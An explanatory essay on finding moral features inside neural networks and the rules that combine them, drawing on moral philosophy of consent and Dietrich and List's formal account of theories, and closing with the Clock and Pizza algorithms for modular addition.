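# Finding morally relevant features in a neural network and finding the rule that combines them

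## Features, combination rules and principles, with a worked example

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers developed its methods on subjects such as grammar, curves in images and facts about cities, and now apply them to moral subjects too. When a user asks a language model whether an act is wrong, the network may hold information, before it answers, about how much harm the act does, what the agent intended and whether the other person agreed. Each of these is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally. The answer ("wrong" or "permissible") is the verdict.

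A researcher who has found such a feature can go on to ask more about it. There are four questions, and they come in this order:

1. Does the network represent the feature? It does if someone can read the feature from the network's internal state.
2. Does the network use the feature? It does if changing the representation changes the verdict.
3. How does the network combine the feature with others? The function that takes the used features to a verdict is the combination rule. It may contain weights, vetoes and interactions, an interaction being a case where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.
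4. Which moral principle, if any, does the combination express? A moral principle is a general claim about what makes acts right or wrong.

Each question needs its own kind of evidence, and most of the standard methods bear on representation and use.

### Reading a feature from a hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its hidden state. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer adds its output to the vector from the layer below, so the hidden state at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

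A single number in this vector rarely matches anything a person would name. One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of hidden states. If harm corresponds to a direction, the projection of a hidden state onto that direction measures how strongly harm is present. The survey treats this linear picture as an approximation that works for some concepts and fails for others. It also uses the word "feature" for the direction itself and includes causal influence in the definition, which would merge the question of whether a network represents something with the question of whether it uses that representation.

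A probe is a simple classifier that reads a feature from hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to 2015 work that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. To build a probe for harm, a researcher writes descriptions of acts, labels each as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, records the hidden states at one layer and fits a classifier to them. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) follows the usual procedure of fitting one logistic regression per layer on 80 per cent of the examples and testing it on the remaining 20 per cent. High accuracy on the test examples means that the hidden states contain the information. This result still needs checking, because a probe can detect something that merely correlates with the target, such as the word "knife" instead of harm, and a very flexible probe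 can fit noise. Researchers therefore train the same probe on random labels and measure how far the real accuracy exceeds that baseline.

Finding information with a probe does not show that the network uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews what probes have recovered from hidden states, including sentence structure, world knowledge, and the correct answer in cases where the model output a fabricated one.

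A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that finds candidate features without labels. It approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, usually several times larger than the number of dimensions in the hidden state. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the vectors, so most of them stay inactive for any given token. A person or an automated pipeline then infers a name for each vector, such as "consent", from the texts that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features SAEs extract may have no causal role, or may be illusory.

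### Changing a hidden state

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Probes and SAEs, as used above, only observe the network, so a researcher has to intervene to find out whether it uses a feature.

Steering adds a direction v to the model's hidden state h during a run, so the model continues from h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to get v is to average the hidden states over texts that have a property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Researchers have built a refusal direction this way from prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, and Barez and colleagues report that steering along it strongly changes how often the model refuses. Such a change is evidence that the direction causally influences the model's behavior. But a direction can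 also include other properties that correlate with the intended one. Descriptions of harmful acts tend to use unpleasant words, so a "harm" direction may change the model's verdict partly through vocabulary.

In ablation, the researcher removes part of a network's computation and checks how the output changes. They can set a component's activity to zero or to its average, or subtract from the hidden state its projection onto one direction. A large change shows that the removed part contributed, but the part may matter even if nothing changes, because the network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

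In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether a man agreed to be punched, and copies one component's activity from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, the component carries information that the network uses. Researchers usually score the result on a continuous scale, such as the gap between the model's scores for two possible answers, which can change even when the answer stays the same.

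If all these tests come out positive for harm and for consent, the network represents and uses both, but the tests don't show how it combines them. Barez and colleagues say that neither locating a representation nor steering with it reveals the mechanism behind a behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka likewise treat locating features as one part of reverse-engineering a network. Research on circuits, the sets of connected components that jointly produce a behaviour, comes closer to showing how features are combined, though Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

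### Twelve cases and two rules

A small example shows how much room is left. Let harm H be 0 (none), 1 (moderate) or 2 (grave). Let intent I be 1 if the agent meant to do harm and 0 if not, and let consent C be 1 if the affected person agreed and 0 if not. That makes twelve possible cases. Now take two rules:

- Rule A gives the verdict "wrong" when 2H + I − 2C is at least 2.
- Rule B gives the verdict "wrong" when H is at least 1 and C is 0.

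| H | I | C | 2H + I − 2C | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | permissible | permissible |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | permissible | permissible |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | permissible | permissible |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | permissible | permissible |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | permissible | permissible |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | permissible | permissible |
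| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **wrong** | **permissible** |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **wrong** | **permissible** |

The rules give the same verdict in ten cases and differ in two, both involving grave harm to someone who agreed to it. Under Rule A, these acts are still wrong because consent only subtracts 2 from a sum of 4 or 5, whereas under Rule B consent makes an act not wrong however grave the harm. Someone who thought a network ran Rule B when it actually ran Rule A would still predict 83 per cent of these verdicts correctly. They might never discover the error if people seldom agreed to grave harm in the test questions.

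Probes would not reveal which rule a network applies, either. Suppose two networks have identical early layers, which work out H, I and C from a written description, but different late layers, which apply Rule A in one network and Rule B in the other. Their hidden states are identical at the last shared layer, so a probe for harm, intent or consent has the same accuracy in both, and an SAE trained there finds the same vectors. Real networks would not divide so neatly, but the same reasoning applies because a probe's accuracy depends on what the hidden state contains, and later layers combine the features.

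Interventions can also fail to reveal the difference if the researcher runs them on the wrong cases. For example, ablating consent in a case of moderate harm with consent flips the verdict from "permissible" to "wrong" in both networks, so both use consent. Raising harm from 1 to 2 while keeping consent would distinguish them, because only the network with Rule A would change its verdict.

Intent has a weight of 1 in Rule A, but it never changes a verdict in these twelve cases. Because 2H − 2C is always even and the threshold is 2, adding 1 can never bring a sum from below the threshold up to it. Under both rules, a failed attempt to injure someone is judged permissible. A researcher who looked only at the verdicts would conclude that the network does not use intent, which is true of the verdicts in these cases, but recording the sum would show it changing by 1 whenever intent changed. With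 a finer scale of harm, intent could also change the verdict. For example, if harm is 0.5 and there is no consent, the sum is 1 without intent and 2 with it, which reaches the threshold.

The verdicts also don't determine what form a rule takes. If the weight on consent in Rule A rises from 2 to 4, Rule A gives the same verdict as Rule B in all twelve cases, although it is still a weighted sum with no veto. The two rules would differ only at a harm of 3, where the sum, 6 − 4, is enough for "wrong" again. Rule A's original verdicts can also be described by a cancelling rule with a limit, in which consent cancels the wrong of moderate harm but not of grave harm.

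### Consent as a weight and consent as cancellation

Moral philosophy has counterparts to both ways of treating consent, and it also has a formal theory that separates the properties that count from how they weigh. Rule A resembles the view that consent is one consideration among several, which can offset some harm but be outweighed by more. Rule B resembles the view that consent removes the wrong. *Outline of the Dual Value Theory*, a text on moral rights, draws a related contrast. The obligation not to interfere with another person's body can end because she waives her right by consenting, or it can remain in force but be outweighed by overwhelmingly strong reasons, as when the law requires doctors to report certain infectious diseases.

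Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, defends a cancelling view in detail. On his account, valid consent cancels a duty that one person owes to another. Unlike an ordinary reason, this duty both counts against the act and bars the agent from appealing to certain reasons in its favour. For example, a surgeon may not weigh a patient's refusal to give up a kidney against the good the kidney would do for someone else. Healey adds that consent supplies no positive reason to act, since a person who agrees to have her knee touched has given nobody a reason to touch it. Rule A departs from this account because it subtracts 2 for consent even when there is no harm to offset, and so scores a harmless act as better if the person agreed to it. This difference changes no verdict in the table.

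Rule B is still much cruder than Healey's view. It returns "wrong" for buying the last cinema seats, which may harm someone who badly needed to see the film but requires nobody's consent. Taking a mouth swab from a sleeping stranger may wrong him without harming him, yet both rules return "permissible". Healey also describes two surgeons who consent to sex with each other when they should be in the operating theatre saving a patient. Neither wrongs the other, but they act impermissibly because of what they owe the patient. Three numbers for harm, intent and consent cannot represent that obligation.

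Healey's account is compatible with Rule A's verdict in the two disputed cases. Once consent has cancelled the duty, the pain the act will cause again counts as an ordinary reason against it, and the agent needs a strong enough reason in favour. If the harm is grave and there is little reason to cause it, the act can still be impermissible on balance. A philosopher who holds that consent cancels duties could therefore judge an act wrong where Rule B returns "permissible".

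### One rule, several principles

Even if researchers knew for certain which rule a network runs, they would still not know the principle behind it. Rule B fits Healey's claim that consent cancels a duty, but it also fits a rival view, which he attributes to Michelle Dempsey, that consent permits the agent to disregard the other person's pain. It also fits the bare conviction, which *Consent and Normativity* describes as nearly universal, that valid consent makes an impermissible act permissible.

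The same goes for Rule A. Someone might defend its verdict on grave harm by saying that consent is evidence about a person's welfare, strong enough to outweigh a moderate injury but not a grave one. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, offers two possible grounds that don't involve weighing consent against harm. Most legal systems refuse to enforce agreements to become a slave or to be killed, and he suggests that the moral basis may be that these rights are inalienable, or that nobody can create an obligation to do something immoral.

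Medical ethicists have argued for decades over this gap between a rule and its justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out seven arguments for the fairly settled requirement that doctors get a competent adult's informed and voluntary agreement before a substantial intervention. The arguments appeal to protection of the patient, autonomy, prevention of abuse, trust in medicine, self-ownership, freedom from domination, and personal integrity. They all support the requirement but differ on which edge cases it covers. It is hard to explain by public trust alone why the requirement should hold where the public could never find out about a violation, or by protection of health alone why doctors must respect a competent Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion.

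The transfusion example also shows that a principle can affect the verdict through the definition of a feature, before a rule combines the features. If doctors force the transfusion on the patient, consent is 0. If "harm" means only damage to health, harm is also 0 and Rule B returns "permissible". If "harm" also includes having one's refusal overridden, harm is at least 1 and Rule B returns "wrong".

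## Moral theories that count the same things and weigh them differently

Rules A and B count the same three features but weigh consent differently, and moral theories can differ in the same way. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) give a formal account of moral theories that separates which properties matter from how they weigh against each other. They show that a function and a relation can together represent any theory in a very large class. The function picks out which properties matter in each context, and the relation specifies which sets of those properties outweigh which others.

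### The two parts of a moral theory

The framework comes from decision theory. A context K is a situation in which an agent has to choose, and [K] is the set of her options. A theory's verdicts form a function R, which assigns to each context K the set R(K) of permissible options. R(K) may contain all, some or none of the options in [K].

Dietrich and List sort the properties of an option in a context, such as a dish on a menu, into three kinds. Option properties, such as "vegetarian", depend only on the dish. Context properties, such as "offers at least two dishes", depend only on the menu. Relational properties, such as "most calorific", depend on both, since the same dish can have the most calories on one menu and not on another.

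The pair that represents a theory consists of:

- a normative relevance function N, which assigns to each context K the set N(K) of properties that matter there;
- a weighing relation ⊵ between sets of properties, where S ⊵ S′ means that S outweighs S′ or ties with it.

The weighing relation need not rank every pair of sets, and it need not be transitive. Now let N(x, K) be the set of properties that option x has and that matter in K. The permissible options are

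R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K]}.

An option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or tie with those of every other available option. For a utilitarian, the only relevant properties are levels of total welfare, and a total welfare of 15 outweighs a total welfare of 10.

Rules A and B fit this format even though they judge acts one at a time. For both rules, N(K) contains the levels of harm, intent and consent in every context K. If a rule returns "permissible" for a set of these properties, that set outweighs every set, and if it returns "wrong", that set outweighs none. The two rules therefore have the same N but different weighing relations.

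The format is more general than a ranking of options from best to worst. Dietrich and List illustrate this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium or the small one. Offered only the medium and the small, she must take the small one. No single ranking of slices gives both verdicts, because the first requires a tie between medium and small, and the second requires small to rank above medium. The pair gives both verdicts if the relational property "biggest on offer" counts as relevant and a slice without it outweighs a slice with it.

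Dietrich and List also prove that the format can represent a set of verdicts exactly when the set meets one condition. An option x in a given context must be right if, for every option y available there, there is some context in which an option with exactly x's properties is right and one with exactly y's properties is available. How strict this condition is depends on which properties are allowed. If "being option x in context K" counts as a property, every conceivable set of verdicts meets the condition, but the representation only lists the verdicts again. The result is therefore informative only once someone has decided which properties are serious candidates.

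### Two theories of rights

Dietrich and List describe two theories that count only the rights an agent would violate by choosing an option. On the counting theory, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", a smaller set of violations outweighs a larger one. On the strict theory, the set with no violations outweighs every set, and a set with any violations does not outweigh any set, including itself.

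| Violations by each option | Counting theory permits | Strict theory permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | the option with 0 | the option with 0 |
| 0, 0, 2 | both options with 0 | both options with 0 |
| 1, 2, 5 | the option with 1 | **nothing** |
| 2, 2 | both options | **nothing** |
| 1 (no alternative) | that option | **nothing** |

In general, the counting theory and the strict theory permit the same options whenever at least one option violates no rights. The smallest number of violations is then zero, so both theories permit exactly the options with none. If every option violates a right, the counting theory still permits those with the fewest violations, while the strict theory permits nothing.

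How often the theories agree therefore depends on which choices one examines. Suppose each option can violate 0, 1, 2 or 3 rights. The theories disagree when every option violates at least one right, which happens in 9 of the 16 possible combinations (56 per cent) with two options, 27 of 64 (42 per cent) with three, and about 6 per cent with ten. Someone who studied only choices with many options could easily mistake one theory for the other.

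The strict theory's verdicts also depend on the definition of permissibility. Dietrich and List discuss an alternative on which an option is permissible unless some other option's properties strictly outweigh its own. Under this definition, all three options in the menu with 1, 2 and 5 violations become permissible instead of none, because the strict theory's relation doesn't rank their sets of properties against each other. The relevant properties and the weighing relation haven't changed, so predicting a verdict also requires knowing how the theory gets from the relation to permissibility.

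### Six distinctions between theories

Dietrich and List use the pair to define six familiar distinctions in moral philosophy, four about N and two about the weighing relation. For each distinction, they also ask whether every set of verdicts that fits the format could come from a theory of the first kind named.

| Distinction | A theory is of the kind named first if | Always possible with the same verdicts? |
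|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist or non-consequentialist | only option properties matter | No |
| Universalist or relativist | the same properties matter in every context | Yes |
| Agent-neutral or agent-relative | what matters does not vary with the agent; or, on another definition, no relevant property depends on who the agent is | Yes on the former definition, no on the latter |
| Monistic or pluralistic | each option has exactly one relevant property | Only by redefining the properties |
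| Teleological or non-teleological | the weighing relation is transitive, and every set ties with itself | No, though perhaps for most plausible theories |
| Atomistic or holistic | adding the same properties to two sets never changes which outweighs the other | Only by redefining the properties |

The two rights theories share N, so they fall on the same side of the first four distinctions. Knowing which properties a person or network uses therefore could not reveal which of the two theories it follows. They differ on teleology, because on the strict theory a set of violations does not tie with itself. Both are atomistic. The counting theory is equivalent to giving each violation a weight of −1 and adding the weights. The strict theory passes the test for atomism only because the test is limited to sets that the relation ranks, and the strict relation ranks no two sets that both contain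 a violation. No assignment of weights reproduces the strict theory, since any two sums can be compared.

A thought experiment by Bernard Williams illustrates a difference in N. A captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine if Jim, a passer-by, kills one himself. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim must accept. Dietrich and List contrast this with a theory in which it also matters whether the chooser does the killing, and any option involving such a killing ranks below any option without one. On that theory, Jim must refuse. The captain still may not kill the ten, even though the outcome is the same as when Jim refuses, because the captain would be both the chooser and the killer.

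### The same verdicts from different theories

Moral theories can reach the same verdicts about what is permissible for different reasons. Dietrich and List call this the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", where deontic content means those verdicts. They compare it to the philosopher W. V. Quine's claim that different scientific theories can fit all the same observations.

In one of their examples, two parents, Alf and Bert, should each give their own child's welfare twice the weight of the other child's. Suppose one option gives Alf's child a welfare of 5 and Bert's child 3, and a second gives them 3 and 6. Alf compares 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 with 2 × 3 + 6 = 12 and must choose the first option. Bert compares 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 with 3 + 2 × 6 = 15 and must choose the second. One can write this theory with a separate weighing relation for each parent. One can also use a single relation,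 either by adding the agent's identity to the relevant properties or by replacing the two children's welfare with "my child's welfare" and "the other child's welfare". All three versions give the same verdicts, but they differ in which properties they count as relevant and how they weigh them.

A more contested example concerns three ways to help people: curing one young person of a terminal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or saving several billion from a very slight one. Suppose the total welfare is 5,000 for the first option, 10,000 for the second and 15,000 for the third. Many people would choose the second over the first and the third over the second, but the first over the third. The philosopher Larry Temkin treats cases like this as evidence that "better than" is not transitive. Dietrich and List keep the weighing relation transitive by adding a relational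 property, disrespect, which the third option has only when the young person could be cured instead. Disrespectful options rank below all others, and otherwise more welfare is better.

Both accounts match the three pairwise choices, but they can give different verdicts when all three options are available. If the options form a cycle, none outweighs both of the others, so the standard formula makes none of them permissible. On the account with disrespect, helping the billions is disrespectful, and we should save the 10,000. The three-way choice can therefore distinguish explanations that agree on every pairwise choice, although a defender of the cycle could adopt a different definition of permissibility.

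Which properties matter is as uncertain as how to weigh them. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz describes their approach as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, in which people evaluate options as combinations of properties, except that the relevant properties can change with the situation. He asks what makes a property relevant. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup matters predicts her choice just as well. Schwarz suggests defining the relevant properties as the agent's reasons. That rules out cup colour, but the model then can't be used to explain what a reason is.

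Schwarz also points out that many ordinary reasons have no place in such a model. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but only because it affects whether the umbrella will keep the walker warm and dry, which is what she ultimately cares about. Schwarz distinguishes reasons that describe what ultimately matters from reasons that indicate which option will promote it, and he holds that Dietrich and List model only the first kind. The same distinction applies to moral features. For example, the presence of a weapon may count against an act only because it makes injury likely.

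### Can every theory be rewritten as consequentialist?

Much of the debate about underdetermination concerns act-consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, shows how to rewrite other theories in this form by ranking outcomes according to the considerations that make acts right or wrong on the original theory. Portmore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Consequentializing*, does this for a theory on which God's will, as expressed in the Ten Commandments, makes acts right or wrong. The consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below outcomes in which she doesn't, so lying is wrong on both theories, but for different reasons.

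To reach some verdicts, a consequentialist has to rank outcomes differently for different agents. Most people think Abe shouldn't break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises are worse than one. A consequentialist can agree by ranking the outcomes from Abe's position, where his own broken promise counts for more because he has a special responsibility for his own acts.

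Other verdicts are harder for consequentialism to accommodate. Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that it can't allow situations in which every available act is wrong, and the strict rights theory produces such a situation whenever every option violates a right. A transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes must have at least one with nothing above it. One proposed solution is a cyclic ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, but this doesn't help when the agent has only one option. Dreier, in *In Defense of Consequentializing*, claims only that every plausible theory has a consequentialist equivalent, and he rejects theories with these dilemmas as implausible. Dietrich and List agree with Brown. On their definition, even Sen's rule about cake is not consequentialist, because whether a slice is the biggest depends on what else is on the plate. They concede that a ranking always exists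 if one describes options so finely that each can occur in only one context, but they consider such a ranking uninformative.

If the rewriting succeeds, Dreier thinks the choice between the theories matters little, because they are two notations for one view, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He argues that our ordinary notion of a good outcome has too little content of its own to be separated from the notion of what we ought to choose. Portmore thinks the choice matters a great deal, because a moral theory has to specify what makes acts right, and two theories can agree on which acts are right but disagree about what makes them right.

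The encyclopedia's example is a believer who holds that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills whatever produces the most pleasure. She agrees with a utilitarian about every act. But if she became convinced that God wills people to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that doing so was right, and the utilitarian would not. The two theories therefore commit people to different changes of mind, which is hard to explain if they differ only in notation. Even if Dreier's view is right, it applies only to theories that agree in every possible situation, so it gives no reason to treat the counting and strict rights theories as equivalent just because they agree on some sample of menus.

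### Factors that do not add up

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a famous pair by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes to drown his cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

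Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that this inference depends on the assumption that a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference in every pair of otherwise identical cases. The assumption would hold if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions from each factor, but Kagan asked why the contributions should be added rather than, for example, multiplied. He also noted that killing seems far worse than letting die in other matched pairs, so if one pair could settle the question for all cases, different pairs would prove contradictory conclusions.

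A calculation shows how the inference fails. Let a be 1 if the agent allows a death and 0 if he causes it, and let m be 1 if he wants the victim dead and 0 if not. Suppose the wrongness of the act is 10 − 8a(1 − m). Smith and Jones both want their cousins dead, so both score 10. Without malice, killing still scores 10, but letting die scores only 2. The difference between killing and letting die matters a great deal under this rule, but Rachels's pair can't show it because both men act with malice, which makes 8a(1 − m) zero whatever the value of a.

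Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that additivity itself is often less important than this dispute suggests, because it puts almost no limits on the values of whole situations. Whatever values one gives to the wholes, one can nearly always give their parts values that add up to them. He uses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. Give the four combinations these values:

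| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 5 | 1 |
| Vicious | −2 | 2 |

Adding a fixed value for happiness to a fixed value for virtue can't give these numbers, because happiness adds 4 for the virtuous and subtracts 4 for the vicious. Brown's definition of additivity uses parts that don't overlap. Here the parts are four claims, each of which denies one of the four combinations. Let "not both virtuous and happy" be worth −3, "not both virtuous and unhappy" 1, "not both vicious and happy" 4, and "not both vicious and unhappy" 0. The last three claims are true of a virtuous and happy person, so the total is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. The same method gives the correct totals for the other combinations, which are 1 for virtuous and unhappy, −2 for vicious and happy, and 2 for vicious and unhappy.

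Brown concludes that for parts like these, which can't exist on their own, it doesn't matter whether value is additive, because only the values of the wholes matter. He suggests that "Naive Additive Fallacy" would be a better name for the mistake Kagan describes. Kagan's warning still applies to anyone who has already chosen happiness and virtue as the parts, because the effect of one depends on the other.

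### Holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy takes the dependence of one factor on another much further. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that counts against an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even in favour. In a passage that Dietrich and List quote, he says that an act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it as a protest if the law governs an aspect of private life that it should leave alone. This holism is the core of Dancy's moral particularism, which opposes the generalist idea that a feature has the same moral role wherever it occurs.

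In Dietrich and List's terms, the example violates atomism. Let L be the property of breaking the law, and J the property that the law intrudes on private life. The empty set, with no relevant properties, outweighs {L}, but {L, J} outweighs {J}, so adding J to both sets reverses their order. Dietrich and List observe that Dancy's description also seems to involve a change in which properties matter, since illegality may be no reason at all in some cases. This is a separate claim, because a theory can be holistic even if the same properties matter in every context, and an atomistic theory can count different properties in different contexts.

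A generalist can reply by replacing L with two properties, "breaks a law that stays within its proper limits" and "breaks a law that intrudes on private life". The first always counts against an act and the second always counts in favour. Dietrich and List show that such a redescription is always possible if properties can be defined freely. They build a new property out of each combination of the old ones, so that every option has exactly one relevant property, with no others to interact with. But they warn that the result may be very artificial, and that for a fixed list of natural properties some sets of moral judgments may remain holistic.

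Holism alone also doesn't rule out a general rule. The order for L and J is the same every time those properties occur, so one could write it down and apply it to new cases. A particularist needs the stronger claim that no manageable list of properties is complete, because some further circumstance could always reverse the order again. A generalist must show that redescribing the properties removes all the exceptions before the properties become as specific as "being option x in context K".

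## Small networks that add numbers with the same features and different algorithms

Language models are too large for anyone to follow every step from a moral feature to a verdict. Small networks trained on arithmetic are simple enough to follow from input to answer, and researchers have studied one task, modular addition, for years. Two kinds of network trained on this task represented numbers in the same way and gave the same answers, but seemed to calculate those answers by different methods.

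### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero whenever the total reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 9 + 6 = 15 becomes 3. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with a modulus of 59. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every answer c from 0 to 58. Its answer is the c with the highest score. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can check them all.

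The network first turns each number into a vector, called its embedding, which it learns during training. In many training runs the embeddings end up on a circle, although nobody told the network to arrange them that way. The number t then has the coordinates

(cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency, and it sets the order of the numbers around the circle. With k = 1, the numbers run in sequence, as on a clock face. With k = 17, each number is 17 places after the one before it, so the nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies. The cosines and sines are the network's features, as harm and consent were the features in Rules A and B.

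### Clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how one such network adds, and Zhong and colleagues call the method Clock. Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, and trigonometry gives the coordinates of the new angle as sums of products:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = cos wa · sin wb + sin wa · cos wb

The algorithm has three steps:

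1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates as above, which gives the point at angle w(a + b).
3. Score each candidate c by how closely its own position on the circle matches that point.

The resulting score is

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

Step 2 requires the network to multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. A transformer can do this with its attention layer, which controls how much information each token takes from the others, because the layer multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input.

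### Pizza

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with constant attention, in which the layer always passes on the same equal mix of the two embeddings. These networks can't multiply one input by the other in that layer. They still have ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, and this is enough to compute absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The networks learned a method that the researchers named Pizza:

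1. Place a and b on the circle, as in Clock.
2. Average the two points. Call the midpoint (x, y).
3. Compute α = |x| − |y| and β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.
4. Score each candidate c as α cos wc + β sin wc.

To see why this works, write the midpoint as

(x, y) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the correct answer. It may be on either side of the centre, depending on the sign of the first factor. Step 3 removes that ambiguity and doubles the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line, and the area closest to each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. The score is approximately

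Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Trained networks use a more complicated version of step 3, but their scores have the same form.

### One sum by both methods

For example, with a modulus of 12 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are 30 degrees apart. In the sum 9 + 6, the number 9 lies at 270 degrees, with coordinates (0, −1), and 6 lies at 180 degrees, with coordinates (−1, 0).

Clock multiplies the cosines and sines of the two inputs to get a new cosine, 0 × (−1) − (−1) × 0 = 0, and a new sine, 0 × 0 + (−1) × (−1) = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90 degrees, the position of 3, so 3 gets a score of 1.

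Pizza averages the points to get (−0.5, −0.5). Then α = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and β = (1 − 0)/√2 = 0.71. The point (0, 0.71) also lies in the direction of 3, but it is closer to the centre, so 3 gets a score of only 0.71.

The same calculation for other sums shows how the Pizza score changes:

| Sum (modulus 12) | Difference a − b | Clock score of the correct answer | Pizza score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
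| 8 + 7 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 9 + 6 = 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The farther apart two points on the circle are, the closer their midpoint is to the centre. Pizza's later steps preserve the midpoint's distance from the centre, so its scores contain the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Clock adds the angles of the two points, which gives another point on the circle however far apart they are.

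Pizza therefore fails when two numbers lie exactly opposite each other. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the correct answers are 0 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but the factor still falls to about 0.03 for the worst pairs. Using several circles helps because numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

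### Telling the networks apart

Finding the circle can't reveal which algorithm a network uses, because both algorithms start from it. Zhong and colleagues scored embeddings by how closely they matched cosine waves, and a typical Pizza network and a typical Clock network both scored about 99.8 per cent. A probe for the cosine of *a* would work equally well in either network. Destroying the circles would ruin both networks' answers, so the networks use these features as well as representing them. The networks' answers don't distinguish the algorithms either, because both networks get every sum right, whereas Rules A and B disagreed about two cases.

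The researchers therefore looked at the scores behind the answers. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is how much the scores for correct answers vary among sums with the same difference a − b, relative to how much they vary overall. A value near 0 means that the difference almost fully determines the score, as in Pizza. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the network with learned attention.

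Another measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. Pizza depends only on the average of the embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. In Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. For 9 + 6 and the answer 3, the Clock score rises fastest if the embedding of 9 moves in the direction (0, −1) or the embedding of 6 moves in the direction (−1, 0). These directions are at right angles, so their similarity is 0, whereas in Pizza it is always 1. Averaged over a sample of inputs and answers, the similarity was 99 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33 per cent in the learned-attention network. An exact Clock would average zero over all inputs, so the learned-attention network was not a pure example of the algorithm even by this measure.

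The researchers also cut the embeddings down to a single circle. The constant-attention network then got only 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between a and b. The learned-attention network's accuracy didn't vary with the difference. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

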